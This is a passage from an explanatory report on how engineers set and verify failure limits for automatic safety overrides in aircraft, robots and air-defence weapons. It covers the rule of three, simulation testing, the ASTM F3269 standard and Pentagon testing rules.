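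| Nuisance activation during continuous low flight in mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Faulty activation that creates a collision risk en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

In this scheme, a nuisance activation occurs when a system working as designed activates too early, while a faulty activation results from an error, such as a mistake in the terrain map. Faulty activations have the strictest limits because they can endanger people who were flying safely.

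The limit for failing to clear the terrain makes little sense per flight hour. If a light aircraft needed rescuing once in 100,000 hours, an override that never worked would fail only that often and easily meet the limit. A limit per emergency would be better. LeClair and colleagues argue for a similar standard, that an override should avoid the ground more reliably than an average pilot could in the time remaining when it fires. Their worked example uses a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. In the Tulsa simulations, which included some extreme situations, about 1 activation in 65 failed.

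To judge the overall effect, LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio:

**risk ratio = collisions with the override / collisions without it**

Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes into terrain without an override and 23 with one. Of those 23, 20 are of a kind the override was not designed to prevent, 2 are crashes it activates but fails to prevent, and 1 is a crash it causes. The risk ratio is 23 / 100 = 0.23. If the override's faults caused 80 crashes instead of 1, the ratio would be 1.02 and the fleet would be safer without it.

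Failure limits are hard to check for software because the same error occurs whenever the same conditions arise. Aviation standards therefore also regulate how developers write and test the code. They grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. LeClair and colleagues propose level C for this override. At level C, developers' tests must run every statement in the program at least once, while levels A and B require more thorough coverage.

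Level C is defensible only if the autopilot stays independent of the override. A normal autopilot limits how sharply it moves the controls, whatever command it receives. A faulty override could still steer the aircraft towards a hill, but it couldn't move the controls to their limits. LeClair and colleagues also call for a clear alert and an emergency procedure, so the pilot can cancel a faulty activation. They concede that this is harder in cloud, where the pilot has to compare several instruments to tell whether the danger is real.

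### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International's F3269 is the best-known standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. The first version, in 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision widened it to aircraft in general. It describes the same basic arrangement as the Simplex architecture, but calls the main controller the "complex function" and the backup controller the "recovery function".

The standard lets developers focus their strictest checks on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function instead of proving that the complex function always behaves well. They must still define the dangers that these parts protect against and show that they keep the aircraft within safe limits. This means showing that the monitor detects each danger early enough, allowing for sensor delays, and that the recovery function can handle every state in which it might take control.

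F3269 is a voluntary standard, so it becomes a route to approval only if a regulator accepts it for that purpose.

This division of work may become more important as robots use large AI models to interpret what they see and plan what to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's strong benchmark results don't show that the whole machine will behave safely. It recommends proving what engineers can prove about the simpler parts, testing the rest, and using the test results to set the monitor's thresholds. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well this combination works.

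### The rule of three

A perfect test record still leaves some doubt, and the rule of three measures how much. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a perfect record only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Applied to some of the evidence above, and assuming that every trial succeeded, the rule gives:

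| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 (the humanoid's broken links) | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,500 (the number of early F-16 recoveries) | 0.12% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The table gives the exact answer for 12 trials because the shortcut is slightly too high when there are few trials. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

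The rule also applies to flight hours. If Blackbird's 61.3 flight hours had included no nuisance activations, the true rate could still have been one every 20 hours. Supporting the limit of one in 1,000 hours requires 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation. The strictest limit, for faulty activations en route, requires 300,000 hours without one, or about 34 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

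Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred dives at the same mountain in the same weather give little evidence about how the system will perform at other mountains. If engineers change the software after a failure, they can't simply carry over the earlier successes, because the new version may have new faults.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. LeClair and colleagues doubt that flight tests and simulator sessions alone could establish the failure rate of such a complex system, and they consider large sets of randomised simulations necessary. Simulations can also include crashes without hurting anyone.

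But a simulation can only reveal failures that its model can produce. By the rule of three, the delivery robot's 4,000 simulated runs without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.1%, yet the real robot often broke its 1 m limit with the same look-ahead. A million more runs would have made the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Engineers therefore check the simulation's predictions with real tests, particularly near the machine's performance limits.

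### Testing weapons

Weapons are harder to test because the enemy tries to make them fail. Terrain doesn't adapt to an aircraft that avoids it, but an opponent who learns how a battery recognises missiles can build decoys that fool it. The rule of three holds only if future conditions resemble the trials, so a perfect test record may stop being a good guide as soon as a war starts. Testers can prepare by having a separate team play the enemy, with permission to jam, deceive and look for weaknesses, but that team may not think of everything a real enemy would try.

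Real use is also too rare to settle the question. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war were with friendly aircraft, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Peacetime live firings are too expensive to provide the missing data. A modern Patriot missile costs around $4 million, so 300 test shots would cost more than a billion dollars.

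But testers can gather much of the evidence about an override without a live missile. The Tulsa method could work for air defence. Testers would replay recorded air traffic through a battery's software, with the launchers disconnected, and count the friendly aircraft it classified as missiles. If a replay of 41,000 sorties, about as many as the coalition flew in 2003, produced no such errors, the plausible error rate would be below about one in 14,000 sorties. Testers could then add false tracks to an exercise without telling the crew when, and measure how many of the resulting engagements the crew stopped and how long that took.

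Finding a fault is only useful if somebody acts on it. The army's own tests had found that the Patriot system made misclassifications, but before 2003 the army hadn't trained crews to deal with them. An assurance case should reveal such a gap. If the claim that a crew will catch the software's errors depends on training, the case has to include evidence that the crew received the training and that it worked.

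The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. When developers change a weapon after its initial operational testing, they must repeat earlier tests to check that its safety features still work, and examine any new operating state the change creates. A change in the weapon's operating environment can also require new tests. President Trump has since ordered a new version of the directive, which may have changed these rules.

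In December 2024, the Defense Department also issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The directive and the manual create a lot of work for testers, since software may change many times a year. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff from 94 to 46. Automated replays can repeat old tests with little effort after each update, but people still have to design the new tests needed when the weapon or the enemy changes.
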